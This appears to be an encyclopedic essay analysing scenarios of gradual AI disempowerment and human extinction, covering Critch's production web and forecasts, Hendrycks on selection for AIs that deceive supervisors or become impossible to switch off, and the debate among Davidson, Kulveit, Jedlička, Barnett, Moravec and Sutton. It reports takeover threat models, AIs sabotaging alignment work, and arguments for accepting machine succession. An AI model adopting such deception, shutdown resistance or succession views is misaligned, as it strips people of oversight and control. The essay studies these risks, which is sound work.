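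People have done well up to this point. However, the companies' software learned its aims by imitating human business leaders, and it pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The companies have a reason to keep people content as long as people can shut them down. Once people can no longer do so, the companies have no reason to limit their side effects. They deplete farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines do not. The loss of farmland and drinking water is plausible, but oxygen is a poor example, since burning every known reserve of fossil fuel would use up only a few per cent of it. Critch and Russell compare the web of companies to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater and can poison swimmers as a by-product.

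In Critch's 2021 stories, nobody stops this in time, for several reasons. The companies switch to digital currencies, leaving auditors without a paper trail. American competition law judges harm largely by its effect on consumers, who are getting cheap goods. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the web of companies for their basic needs. The best ending Critch and Russell describe is an orderly shutdown, followed by decades of hardship and possibly famine. In their worst ending, people go to war with the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

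In one version of Critch's story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies. In a much faster version, automated organisations give away houses in the first year and cover the Earth with factories in the second. Critch concludes that the pressure to compete matters more than who gives in to it first, so repairing one company or one AI system would not be enough. The variations show that the order of events makes little difference to the story, but they are not evidence that its ending is likely, because Critch wrote the same ending for all of them.

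The nearest real precedent Critch and Russell cite is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares in minutes. Nobody planned it, and nobody in particular was responsible. But people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage.

A harder problem for the story is that a fully automated firm could still serve its shareholders. It could trade within the web as fast as its rivals and, if its owners began to run short of water, spend some of its profits on getting them water. Competition explains why firms would replace their workers, but not why they would stop serving their owners. In the first versions of the story, they stop because their software never quite learned what people wanted. Critch later gave a reason that does not depend on faulty software.

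### Critch's forecast

Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024) puts the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%. He gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving before the end of 2029. The 85% estimate combines two routes to extinction.

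| Route | Total probability | Part he dates | Last human deaths in that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | 28%, with extinction made certain by 2030 | Before 2040 |
| People gradually cede control to AGI after it arrives | 50% | 40%, between 2030 and 2040 | Between 2040 and 2050 |

Critch calls the second route extinction by industrial dehumanisation, and expects people to die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. In the comments under *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, he says the two routes do not overlap. If an early system escapes control and a machine economy then kills everyone, he counts that in the 35%. The parts of his estimate that have dates add up to 68%, but in the same comments he gives the full total, about 85%, as the chance that everyone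 will be dead by 2050. He also quotes an earlier wording that has 44% instead of 40%, although 80% of 50% is 40%.

By these figures, people have a 65% chance of getting past the first systems, but only a 15% chance of also avoiding extinction by the slower route. So even if they kept control of the first AGIs, their chance of surviving would be less than one in four.

The forecast for the slower route depends on what Critch calls successionism, which means accepting machines as a successor species even though they will cause human extinction within our lifetimes. He expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they die too. Some would care more about their own goals than about humanity, or would not look beyond the next goal. Others might hate humanity, think of AI systems as its children, or be in love with one. People could die out even if the machines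 obeyed their users perfectly, because the users would be people who tolerate this process.

His evidence is his conversations with hundreds of colleagues. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. Even if that is only roughly true, it is alarming. But what people tell a colleague is weak evidence of what they would do, and AI developers are not typical of the voters, soldiers and owners who would also have to go along. One reader objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. They would still need to agree that it was coming and what to do. On the slower route, they would have years to reach agreement, with capable AI to help.

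Another reader asked why the economy itself would kill people if they had solved the problem of control, since machines capable of running it could also kill everyone more quickly. Critch agreed that loss of control was the more likely cause of any extinction completed within the next decade. He thinks the slower route accounts for deaths that come later.

Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, so that they have the money and the motive to lobby for human interests. He has co-founded a healthcare company. The same reader asked how humanity could keep that influence if it had no economic, political or military power. Critch replied that it could not, and that people therefore have to keep some power from the start.

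Nobody can check the probabilities against past cases. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that complete extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, which makes any estimate deeply uncertain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds that there is no scientific way to work out the odds that AI kills everyone, and that people who give a probability of "doom" do not all mean the same thing by it. Critch specifies that he means the death of every human, but his 28% and 40% look more precise than they are because each is four-fifths of a rough guess.

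Critch does not seem to have published a revised forecast. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a newer version of the story, as a possibility to avoid and not as a prediction. In it, people befriend humanoid robots, many come to believe that the robots are conscious, and more and more countries give them legal rights. By 2030 robots are joining the workforce as legal persons. They soon do most of the world's producing and consuming, and they come to hold most of the votes, so they have no need to evade the law. Solar panels then become more profitable than crops and replace them on farmland. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, and robots kill those who turn violent. Most of the rest starve within a few years of the end of farming.

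### Selection among machines

The companies in Critch's stories merely lack a reason to protect people, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would favour machines that actively work against people. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires individuals that differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks, applies these conditions to AI, where companies use many different systems, developers copy the ones that do well, and the others fall out of use. Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI could pass in minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades.

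If one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has a few more profitable options, so it will usually do better and rivals will copy it. Agents that deceive their supervisors have a similar advantage, as do agents that become so entangled with power grids or banks that nobody dares switch them off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, even if the machine has no bad motive. A system that helps people build smarter but less well understood successors also counts as selfish, because it reduces human control. One careful laboratory would not solve the problem, since less careful competitors would overtake it.

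But people decide which systems to copy, at least for now, so the process is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Breeders have made dogs far friendlier to people than wolves are, and a company might drop an agent whose actions led to a lawsuit. Hendrycks could answer that people often choose badly, as when they pick the most addictive app, and that they would have much less say once AI systems were developing the next generation. The second point is stronger, but it assumes that people have already given up much of their control. Moreover, he concludes only that machines indifferent to human values would run the world, which would be a catastrophe but not in itself extinction.

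Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, claims that humans are unlikely to survive for long once they are disempowered. One possible reason, given by Kulveit and colleagues, is that keeping people alive takes a substantial share of the world's resources. Farming alone occupies more than a third of the world's land. Machines without the goal of keeping people alive would have no reason to set that much land aside if they could use it for something else.

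This is a better argument for billions of deaths than for physical extinction. Eight billion people need a large part of the planet, but a few million could live on very little of it, as people did for most of prehistory. To kill them all, the machines would have to take or poison nearly everything, or hunt down the survivors.

### Why collapse is a different danger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another gradual route to catastrophe that is easily confused with this one. It contrasts "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, with "accumulative" risk, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs. Together these harms weaken markets, democratic institutions and people's trust in one another. A shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes one system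 after another to fail, until civilisation collapses beyond recovery.

Both routes are slow, but in Kasirzadeh's the systems that people depend on break down, while the production web works extremely well without people. A collapse severe enough to stop the power stations and chip factories would stop the machines too. The survivors might be few and miserable, but they would regain their role in the economy because they would have to grow food and make tools by hand.

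The warning signs would also differ. A society heading for collapse should show more frequent failures and slower recoveries, whereas one with a growing production web could report record output for years. Some protections against collapse, such as backup power and spare factories, would also make an automated economy harder to shut down.

### What the argument needs

Humanity's loss of its economic role would lead to extinction by this route only if the automated sector escaped the control of its owners and governments. It would also have to keep taking the resources people live on until nobody was left.

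The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the companies would escape human control. Many firms already sell only to other firms, yet their shareholders can still dismiss the board and inspectors can still close the plant. Critch and Russell are right that companies in the web would not need to protect people to have workers or customers, but owners and laws could give them other reasons to do so. The two cite the oil and tobacco industries as things people built and then struggled to regulate, but those industries had workers, customers and shareholders who defended them. A sector that had cut its ties with people would have far fewer human defenders. Critch and Russell also think that regulation could prevent the story from coming true, much as food safety law protects people from traces of lead too small to notice in a single meal.

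Critch also explains the escape differently in each version. In 2021 it depends on opaque software and missing records, in 2024 on a minority of people who accept extinction, and in 2025 on robots with legal rights. Any of these could happen, but none follows just from machines doing all the work. If the escape happens simply because nobody can switch the machines off, people have already lost control, and the closed loop only determines how they die.

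The claim about resources is stronger, provided the machine economy keeps growing until it runs short of land. The economy might instead stop growing, or expand into space because that is cheaper, which Alexander mentions as a possibility. Either way, it could leave farmland alone for a very long time. Duvenaud's version of the claim is more serious, because taxes or land prices could push people out without any machine breaking the law.

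In the slow scenarios, people would have to fail to act year after year while food and water ran short, whereas a sudden attack would have to surprise them only once. Critch's dates leave roughly a decade between the point of no return and the last deaths. The years before that point matter more, and for much of that time people would be getting richer and see little reason to stop. If they waited until food ran short, they might depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would itself cause a famine.

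## The view that people would keep control or take it back

The loss of work would end in catastrophe only if people also lost control of their economies and governments and then failed to regain it. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could stop working and still be in charge, because they would own the machines, hold political office and have AI that did as they asked. Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* questions whether people would fail to regain control, on the grounds that societies usually respond when a new technology displaces people.

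### Owners without jobs

Davidson wrote his post as rough notes after a couple of days with Kulveit and colleagues' paper, and agrees with much of it. He expects people to stop earning wages, and he accepts that cultures could become more dangerous once they no longer have to keep their members productive. But he does not see why machines would end up with the money.

If AI systems did all the work and received no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital. Suppose wages now make up 60 of every 100 dollars of income, and profits, rent and interest make up the other 40. The owners, who are human, would then collect all 100, so humanity's share of income would stay the same even if nobody worked.

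AI systems that earned wages might not get rich. Programs are easy to copy, so the copies would compete for work until their pay barely covered the cost of the computers they ran on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people. Competition also doesn't obviously favour AI systems that own property. A firm that lets its AI run the business unsupervised may beat a firm that checks every decision, but it gains nothing by letting the AI keep the profits.

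One commenter under the post disputed the argument about wages. Competition pushes companies' costs towards their revenues too, yet some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. AI systems could do the same. They might also be hard to tax, because it is difficult to tell whether a machine buying more computing power is consuming or investing. Davidson found the point about tax interesting, and conceded that AI wages would probably settle a little above the minimum. Both objections matter most if AI systems can own property. Davidson would want a human to own any company that AI ran, at least until strong evidence showed that the AI was deeply aligned with people.

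He makes a similar argument about the state. By his count, a few dozen people run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies. They have every selfish reason to keep control, and if AI does what they ask, they can have truthful advisers who warn them when they are about to lose it. They are few enough to strike a deal, and cooperation is easier because they would deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who cheated could expect retaliation. In the worst case, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker while AI delegates fought the economic or military contest, then take charge of whatever the delegates had won.

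Kulveit objects that in states and large companies, the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them.

### Control by a few people

Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on either misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not do what people want, or power passing to a small number of humans. He thinks both dangers are serious, but people already worry about them under other names. He therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at these dangers, and doubts that it is an important separate risk.

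| What the AI is like | What Davidson expects |
|---|---|
| It seeks power for itself | A familiar kind of AI takeover |
| It does not seek power but serves people poorly | Gradual disempowerment is possible, though this state may not last |
| It does what its owners want | A few people may gain extreme power, but humanity as a whole probably keeps control |

He can imagine everyone losing power even after researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment, but guesses that such scenarios are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". He gives no absolute figures, and it is unclear whether he is comparing these scenarios with each of the two dangers or with both combined. If he means both combined, someone who put their combined chance at 20% would put the chance of everyone losing power this way at 2%, which is still high for an outcome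 that might be permanent.

One of the paper's co-authors objected that a danger need not be as likely as a coup or an AI takeover to deserve attention. Davidson agreed and softened the post's main claim, changing "the convincing versions" of gradual disempowerment to "the most convincing versions". He did not change the estimate, which was still worded the same way in April 2026.

Davidson's conclusion is much less reassuring for most people than for humanity as a whole. He writes that only a small fraction of people would own enough capital to matter, and that economic pressures strongly favour concentrated wealth. If a few hundred people owned the machine economy, humans would technically still control it, but nearly everyone else would have lost both role and control and would depend on the owners' goodwill. Davidson accepts that this could happen without anyone plotting a coup, if the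 elite let markets and competition take their course. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that a few people remain at the top.

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He thinks that even if AI met this standard, people could still lose control, including those at the top. If "aligned" instead means that AI carries out what humanity would want on careful reflection, he agrees that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment, but few people use the word that way. Davidson replied that even under Kulveit's weaker standard, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so they disagree about more than the definition. The co-author added that requiring misalignment is a very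 weak condition, since current systems are not aligned.

### AI that is only partly aligned

Davidson thinks partial alignment, the middle row of the table, is the danger most distinctive of gradual disempowerment, but he doubts it would last. Once AI is highly capable, people could set millions of copies to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the copies are aligned enough to make progress, each improvement should help with the next. If they are so badly aligned that they secretly sabotage the work, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. Partial alignment would persist only if AI neither helped much nor resisted correction, or if people could fix it and chose not to.

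He then tries to make the best case against his own view. His scenario has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI for particular customers. Anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that gives them a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99% of what it produces to its own projects. People adopt beliefs that make this feel acceptable. Some decide the AI's projects are worthwhile, and others say they do not care what happens in twenty years. Most customers prefer AI that does not mention the problem, so companies stop offering versions that do.

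Governments might want to stop people from losing their role and still fail. One country's AI could trust a rival country's AI only after inspecting its training data and code. The rival country would refuse, because the inspecting AI would not have been inspected itself and might pass on secrets. The first country would refuse an inspection for the same reason.

This story does not require anyone to die. People waste nearly all of the future's resources on things they do not value, and they are comfortable enough not to mind. Davidson thinks extinction would take many decades of further cultural change, because people would see death coming and try hard to coordinate. He also considers a version in which companies know how to build truthful AI but prefer to sell AI that flatters people, and eventually fool themselves as well. Davidson found these stories more convincing than he had expected,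 but still unlikely, because AI has to be accurate wherever people can check it, and that accuracy might carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also want the truth for their own sake.

His argument against his own view depends on there being many competitors, but his reassurance about the state depends on there being few. A few dozen decision-makers could coordinate more easily, but they could also rule everyone else more easily. Spreading power more widely protects against such rule but makes it harder to agree on any limit to the competition.

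### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

Kulveit and colleagues treat the transfer of decisions to machines as a warning sign, but Davidson thinks refusing to transfer them could be a grave mistake. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that AI that was truly on their side might govern far better. He compares human leaders in such a world to a ten-year-old responsible for big decisions. People could even gain control in one sense, because they would be more likely to get the results they wanted.

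This argument is strong if the AI takes its aims from people and they can still correct it. A retired owner is no worse off for having a good manager run the firm. But Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it served the American state as an institution, officials would end up approving whatever it recommended. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

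Davidson asked why officials would not see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. In an earlier discussion of the paper, Duvenaud had described one way this could go wrong. A government adopts an AI slightly more capable than people. Officials can change its goals but disagree about what they should be. Some want its instructions to put world peace first, others want national interests first, and it ends up with a muddle of both. Factions keep trying to rewrite the instructions in their own favour. The AI gradually comes to serve the growth of one part of the state, and the rest of the population permanently loses its influence.

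Culture raises a similar problem. Davidson expects people who use AI well to prosper visibly and others to copy them, so that harmful habits become less common. That assumes people can judge who is doing well by a standard that AI has not shaped. Kulveit points out that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it also shapes the demand for it. Having money does not always protect people from this influence. Kulveit's example is the anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, that influence right-wing political discussion in America and, he says, the views of Elon Musk.

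Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. But owners often care more about what sells than about how it affects the audience. Another commenter made a better argument for Davidson's view. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to aristocratic power, partly because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1% of what AI wrote, their material might be as engaging as everyone else's, and readers could then choose it for its message.

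### Why owning capital might not be enough

Even if people own everything at the start, they have to keep their share while the economy changes radically. An index fund buys shares in many listed companies, so its owners can benefit from growth without guessing which company will succeed. In a technological upheaval, though, much of the growth may happen in companies not yet on any index. Kulveit credits this point to Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power through rapid change, using the history of the English landed aristocracy as evidence. Duvenaud uses the same example, and stresses that the aristocrats could see what was happening and still missed most of the new wealth.

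The example of the aristocracy is mixed, because some aristocrats did very well out of industry. The Duke of Bridgewater, for instance, made a fortune from a canal that carried coal from his mines to Manchester, and families who owned coal or city land often stayed rich. The House of Lords also kept its veto over most legislation until 1911, well over a century after the first cotton mills. The aristocracy therefore had a long time to adapt, and people in an AI economy might have much less.

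Davidson answers that people could have AI advisers invest for them, as venture capitalists invest for wealthy clients today, so they would not need index funds. An adviser that good would have told a landowner to buy into canals and mills.

Good advice is of limited use to people who aren't allowed to act on it. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, whatever their advisers recommended, because of ordinary regulation, most of it meant to protect small investors. This example slightly overstates the problem, because anyone could buy shares in Microsoft, which owned a large part of OpenAI. But small investors still missed most of the early growth.

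Another commenter replied that the same rules shut out AI systems at least as firmly, so they favour well-connected humans over everyone else rather than machines over humans. The person answering for Kulveit thought that an AI inside a successful company could copy itself quickly and build on its advantage. But a human investor with the same access could use AI to do this too. Davidson's side has the stronger argument here, though the likely result is again that a few people own almost everything.

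The argument about savings is more damaging to Davidson's position. Kulveit had written that property rights and taxes depend on the state, so people who lived on investments would rely on the state more heavily. Davidson asked how that could be, since property already depends completely on the state. The answer was that wages help people recover from losses. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and a single confiscation or crash could ruin them permanently.

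As a partial remedy, Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income without a new decision to redistribute money each year. This would be safer than an annual payment, because taking property from every household is more conspicuous than failing to renew a benefit. It would still require courts that protected the investments and a government that didn't change the law.

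Duvenaud offers an analogy for how people with property and loyal representatives could still lose. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some have human representatives who honestly argue for their interests, and some have index funds. The important business all happens in the city, among humans who mostly have other aims. The representatives cannot always take part as freely as independent humans, so they become a small and fairly powerless group. Developers and governments keep pushing up land prices and land taxes until even the monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

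The monkeys own one forest and humans own everything else, but people would start out owning the whole economy. The analogy therefore applies only after independent machines, or humans who care little about other people, have acquired a large share of it. It does show how the effects of an obstacle that slows representatives but not their rivals could add up over time.

### Trading the future for an advantage now

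Leaders might give up control knowingly, which is the most direct answer to Davidson's point about them. The co-author who objected to his estimate imagines a deal that makes someone rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over their domain with no limits on what it does. Many people might accept. Those who refused would have to compete with those who had accepted, so they might need to make a similar deal to survive.

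Davidson thought this story relied on misalignment after all, because someone with aligned AI could hand their domain to a successor that shared their aims. The co-author replied that people might give power to a dangerous system even if they knew how to build a safe one, because the safe one could be much slower or more expensive. Suppose two companies start out equal and one uses a fifth of its computing power to make sure its AI is safe. If that slows it down by a fifth for years, it may lose nearly all its customers to the other. Companies that used a known method for aligning AI would then disappear.

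How serious this is depends on whether safety is a continuing burden or mostly a one-off. A company that had to spend three months making its first systems trustworthy, and could then rely on them to keep later ones safe, might recover the lost time. A permanent handicap would be much harder to bear unless every competitor accepted it. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the answer may change as AI does more of the research.

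Rivals could in principle agree to accept the same handicap. The co-author worries that they may fail to agree on how to split the gains from cooperation. Duvenaud says he is unsure whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, which he considers the crucial question. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty, but they might also compete to bind themselves to demands they could not withdraw, and the states with weaker diplomats might reject any complicated agreement for fear of a trap. In another comment, he says that people might be fine if coordination turns out to be easy.

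Truthful advisers would probably help, but leaders already ignore good advice and appoint people who tell them what they want to hear. When a commenter raised this, Davidson suggested that advisers were more likely to give enough warning of absolute disempowerment, or of everyone dying, than of relative disempowerment. That seems right, since people have more reason to listen when their own lives are in danger than when the world is becoming somewhat worse than it could have been.

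### Leaving the problem until it appears

Davidson also thinks most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is visible, it may be too late to respond, and powerful opponents will be trying to block any response. A gradual loss of influence would give people time to notice it and use AI to deal with it. If everyone stood to lose all their power, they would all want a solution.

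Duvenaud partly agrees. He has said that research on AI that suddenly turns against people is still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment offers researchers fewer projects they could start right away. But a slow problem leaves time to respond only if people keep the means to respond. Climate change is slow, and delay in responding has made it more expensive to stop. With AI, the people with the most power to act might also be the ones gaining most from the change, at least until late in the process.

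### Societies that push back

Sociologists would expect people to react before that moment. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Kasirzadeh, for considering only feedback that reinforces the danger, such as wealth that buys influence and then more wealth. He says they leave out feedback in which harm provokes a reaction that reduces it, so the societies they describe slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He proposes five kinds of social process that could change the course of events.

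People react to what they believe a technology is doing, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Voters who blame AI for layoffs may demand a law against it even if the real cause was bad management. A prediction that AI will disempower people could prompt them to prevent that from happening.

Beliefs have larger effects when people organise around them. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are skilled professionals. He also expects resistance from people whose jobs and investments depend on AI, who could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it.

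Early choices can be hard to reverse. In 1846, Parliament settled a dispute over incompatible railway gauges, and its choice shaped Britain's network for generations. Jedlička thinks decisions about who may copy and modify AI models, or what rules the models follow, could have similarly lasting effects.

Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would happen the same way everywhere, which a global and permanent loss of control would seem to require.

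His last group of processes is psychological. In an experiment he cites, Nozawa and colleagues (2026) gave children robots that could not speak but were warm to the touch. The children bonded with them within days and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such bonds may defend AI. Others may feel that AI restricts their freedom. Psychologists have found that people who think they are losing a freedom often try to win it back, a response called reactance.

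Jedlička argues that such reactions could redirect AI well before it reached the level people feared. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI abruptly transforms the world.

### What resistance has been able to do

Jedlička is right that the gradual scenarios pay little attention to conflict, but he overstates the case by saying they contain no feedback against the danger. Kulveit and colleagues discuss such checks but expect them all to weaken together. Jedlička himself notes that they expect AI-equipped security forces to hold back a revolution. The disagreement is therefore about how strong the resistance would be.

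Most of Jedlička's five processes could either strengthen or weaken human control, so they do not settle whether people would keep it or take it back. An early law might protect human decisions for a century, or might give AI companies rights that nobody could later remove. Attachment has already worked in a machine's favour, when users made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o. A cautious country could preserve human control within its borders, or fall behind and lose influence to a reckless one. Jedlička shows that more outcomes are possible than the gradual scenarios allow, but says little about which are likely.

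The protests Jedlička lists have had mixed results. Some people have gone on hunger strike to stop the development of the most advanced AI, and others have tried to sabotage models by planting corrupted material in their training data. Neither has stopped the companies, and he accepts that protests are still too small to halt the spread of AI. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios gave way partly because they needed scripts. A strike over AI works best while the employer still needs the strikers, so it is much better for slowing the loss of a role than for regaining one.

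The Luddites' experience was harsher. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent troops to the textile districts. Modern governments also have reasons to protect the technology. By Jedlička's own account, the American government regards its AI industry as critical to its economic lead and military dominance, and China is investing heavily in AI, partly for military use. He adds that AI companies can use their position to influence lawmakers. Voters who wanted to slow AI down would have to overcome both that influence and their government's own interest in AI.

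People who had lost their jobs could still vote, so legal resistance could continue after strikes had stopped working, provided elections still decided policy. It might succeed in some countries long before others, and voters elsewhere could follow the example of a country where people had kept control and lived well.

People might resist losing control least if they remained comfortable. Jedlička expects conflict to be worst where workers lose their jobs and receive little in return, and thinks the European Union's welfare states may be able to limit the harm. That would spare people much hardship but also remove one of the main reasons to rebel. If people's incomes rose while their influence declined, as in relative disempowerment, they might have no single layoff or price rise to organise against. Jedlička acknowledges that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before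 unrest broke out with little warning, and that a government that suppressed the unrest could emerge stronger.

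## The view that losing the role need not be a loss

How bad it would be for people to lose control is a separate question from how likely it is. Suppose machines came to run nearly everything, but nobody died or went hungry and incomes kept rising. Most of the writers discussed so far would still call this a loss, but others think it could be acceptable, or even something to hope for.

### Peaceful disempowerment

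Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who has since co-founded a company that aims to automate work, distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making eventually shrinks to a very low level, but people keep their rights and property and live alongside AIs that have legal freedoms of their own. He excludes futures in which the AIs later turn on people, subvert the law until people have no rights left, steal enough to leave them dramatically poorer, or heat the atmosphere until nobody can live in it. The production web would therefore count as violent, even though it poisons people only as a by-product.

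Barnett defends relative disempowerment, which by definition excludes most of what people fear. He made this argument to Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, in an online discussion of their paper.

Barnett's main comparison is with the landed aristocracy, an example he takes from Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He accepts that the class lost its dominance but draws a different lesson. Individual aristocrats could still prosper, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense, and nearly everyone else gained too. The aristocrats might have protected their rank for a few more decades by holding industry back, but hardly anyone now thinks they should have.

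How well the aristocrats did depends on which families one counts. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* says that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replies that this counts only the families that kept their position, a tiny remnant of the three or four million nobles in eighteenth-century Europe. The comparison with aristocrats also assumes that somebody benefited from their decline. Mill workers clearly had lives that could go better or worse, but it is far from settled that AIs do.

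In the discussion with Barnett, Ian Turner asked what people could offer AIs in trade if machines did everything better. Barnett answered that people could live on what they owned, as retired people live comfortably on savings, investments and state benefits. Turner also doubted that the law would protect people. Barnett replied that any one person is already helpless against everyone else combined, but doesn't live in constant fear because society enforces laws against murder and theft. Turner was not persuaded, since chimpanzees could never have drawn up a law that kept humans out of their forests. Even if property rights held, AIs would lack one of the reasons workers accept paying for pensions, which is that they expect to grow old themselves, because AIs would not expect to become human.

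Barnett also argues that human interests are not the only ones that count. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by how far it satisfies the preferences of everyone who has any. On this view, it makes no difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. Parents let children grow up, gain power and pursue their own aims as long as they keep to the law, and he thinks sophisticated AIs deserve the same. He asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them. If the child develops a wish of its own, even one as harmless as collecting paperclips, the parents treat the wish as a defect and rewrite the child's mind or replace the child. Most people would find this horrifying, but Barnett thinks it is close to what many AI researchers mean by alignment.

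This is a good argument against making a mind with interests and then ignoring them. It is a weaker argument for sharing the future with such minds, because people could also avoid that wrong by making few or none. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom recommend deciding in advance which kinds to create. They argue that digital minds might benefit so much from so few resources that ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, while naively respecting those interests could be disastrous for humanity.

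*Eigenism* (2026) describes one way that naively adding up welfare could go wrong. If the resources that support one human could support many contented digital minds, a utilitarian who reasons this way should want to replace people altogether. Barnett does not propose this, and his insistence on peace and law rules out doing it by force. But adding up welfare gives no reason to keep any humans in the long run, so their protection has to come from something else, such as rights.

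One LessWrong commenter replied more bluntly to the suggestion that people should come to care about AIs and so mind less about losing power to them, asking, "can I have all your stuff?" The commenter's point was that anyone who adjusts their values to favour whoever takes over will approve of any takeover. The reply is unfair if AIs have interests, since people would then be right to care about them. But it is a useful warning against deciding that AIs have interests just because they are about to take over.

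### Machines as heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a bolder case in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that more and more of this culture exists outside their bodies, in libraries and computers. Culture still depends on people to keep it going, but it will no longer need them once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. At that point, he wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Moravec expected cultural change to sweep the human race away, and he was content with that because he regarded the machines as humanity's offspring. In *Robot* (1999), he called them "children of our minds" who would share people's goals and values, and he thought people would want these children to surpass them.

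In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, Moravec describes a gentler future for people who stay on Earth. Governments tax the robot industries and pay out the money as pensions, lowering the retirement age until it reaches birth. The robots never get the vote. People build corporate law into the robots' characters, and Moravec has few qualms about keeping even superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers can make a robot that enjoys it. Anyone who wants to become far more than human must give up their vote, their pension and the right to live on Earth in return for a severance payment. In space, former humans and runaway companies redesign themselves as they like, and the faster ones tend to consume the slower ones.

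Moravec's pensioners have lost their role but kept control, like the retired owner of a firm. Barnett would give AIs the freedoms that Moravec withholds, and people would lose control as a result. Control is not secure in Moravec's version either. People are supposed to vote on how to govern the companies, but companies competing for customers learn enough about human psychology to steer people the way adults steer toddlers.

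Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which machines learn by trial and error), is among the best-known defenders of succession. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable. He reasoned that nobody runs the world as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

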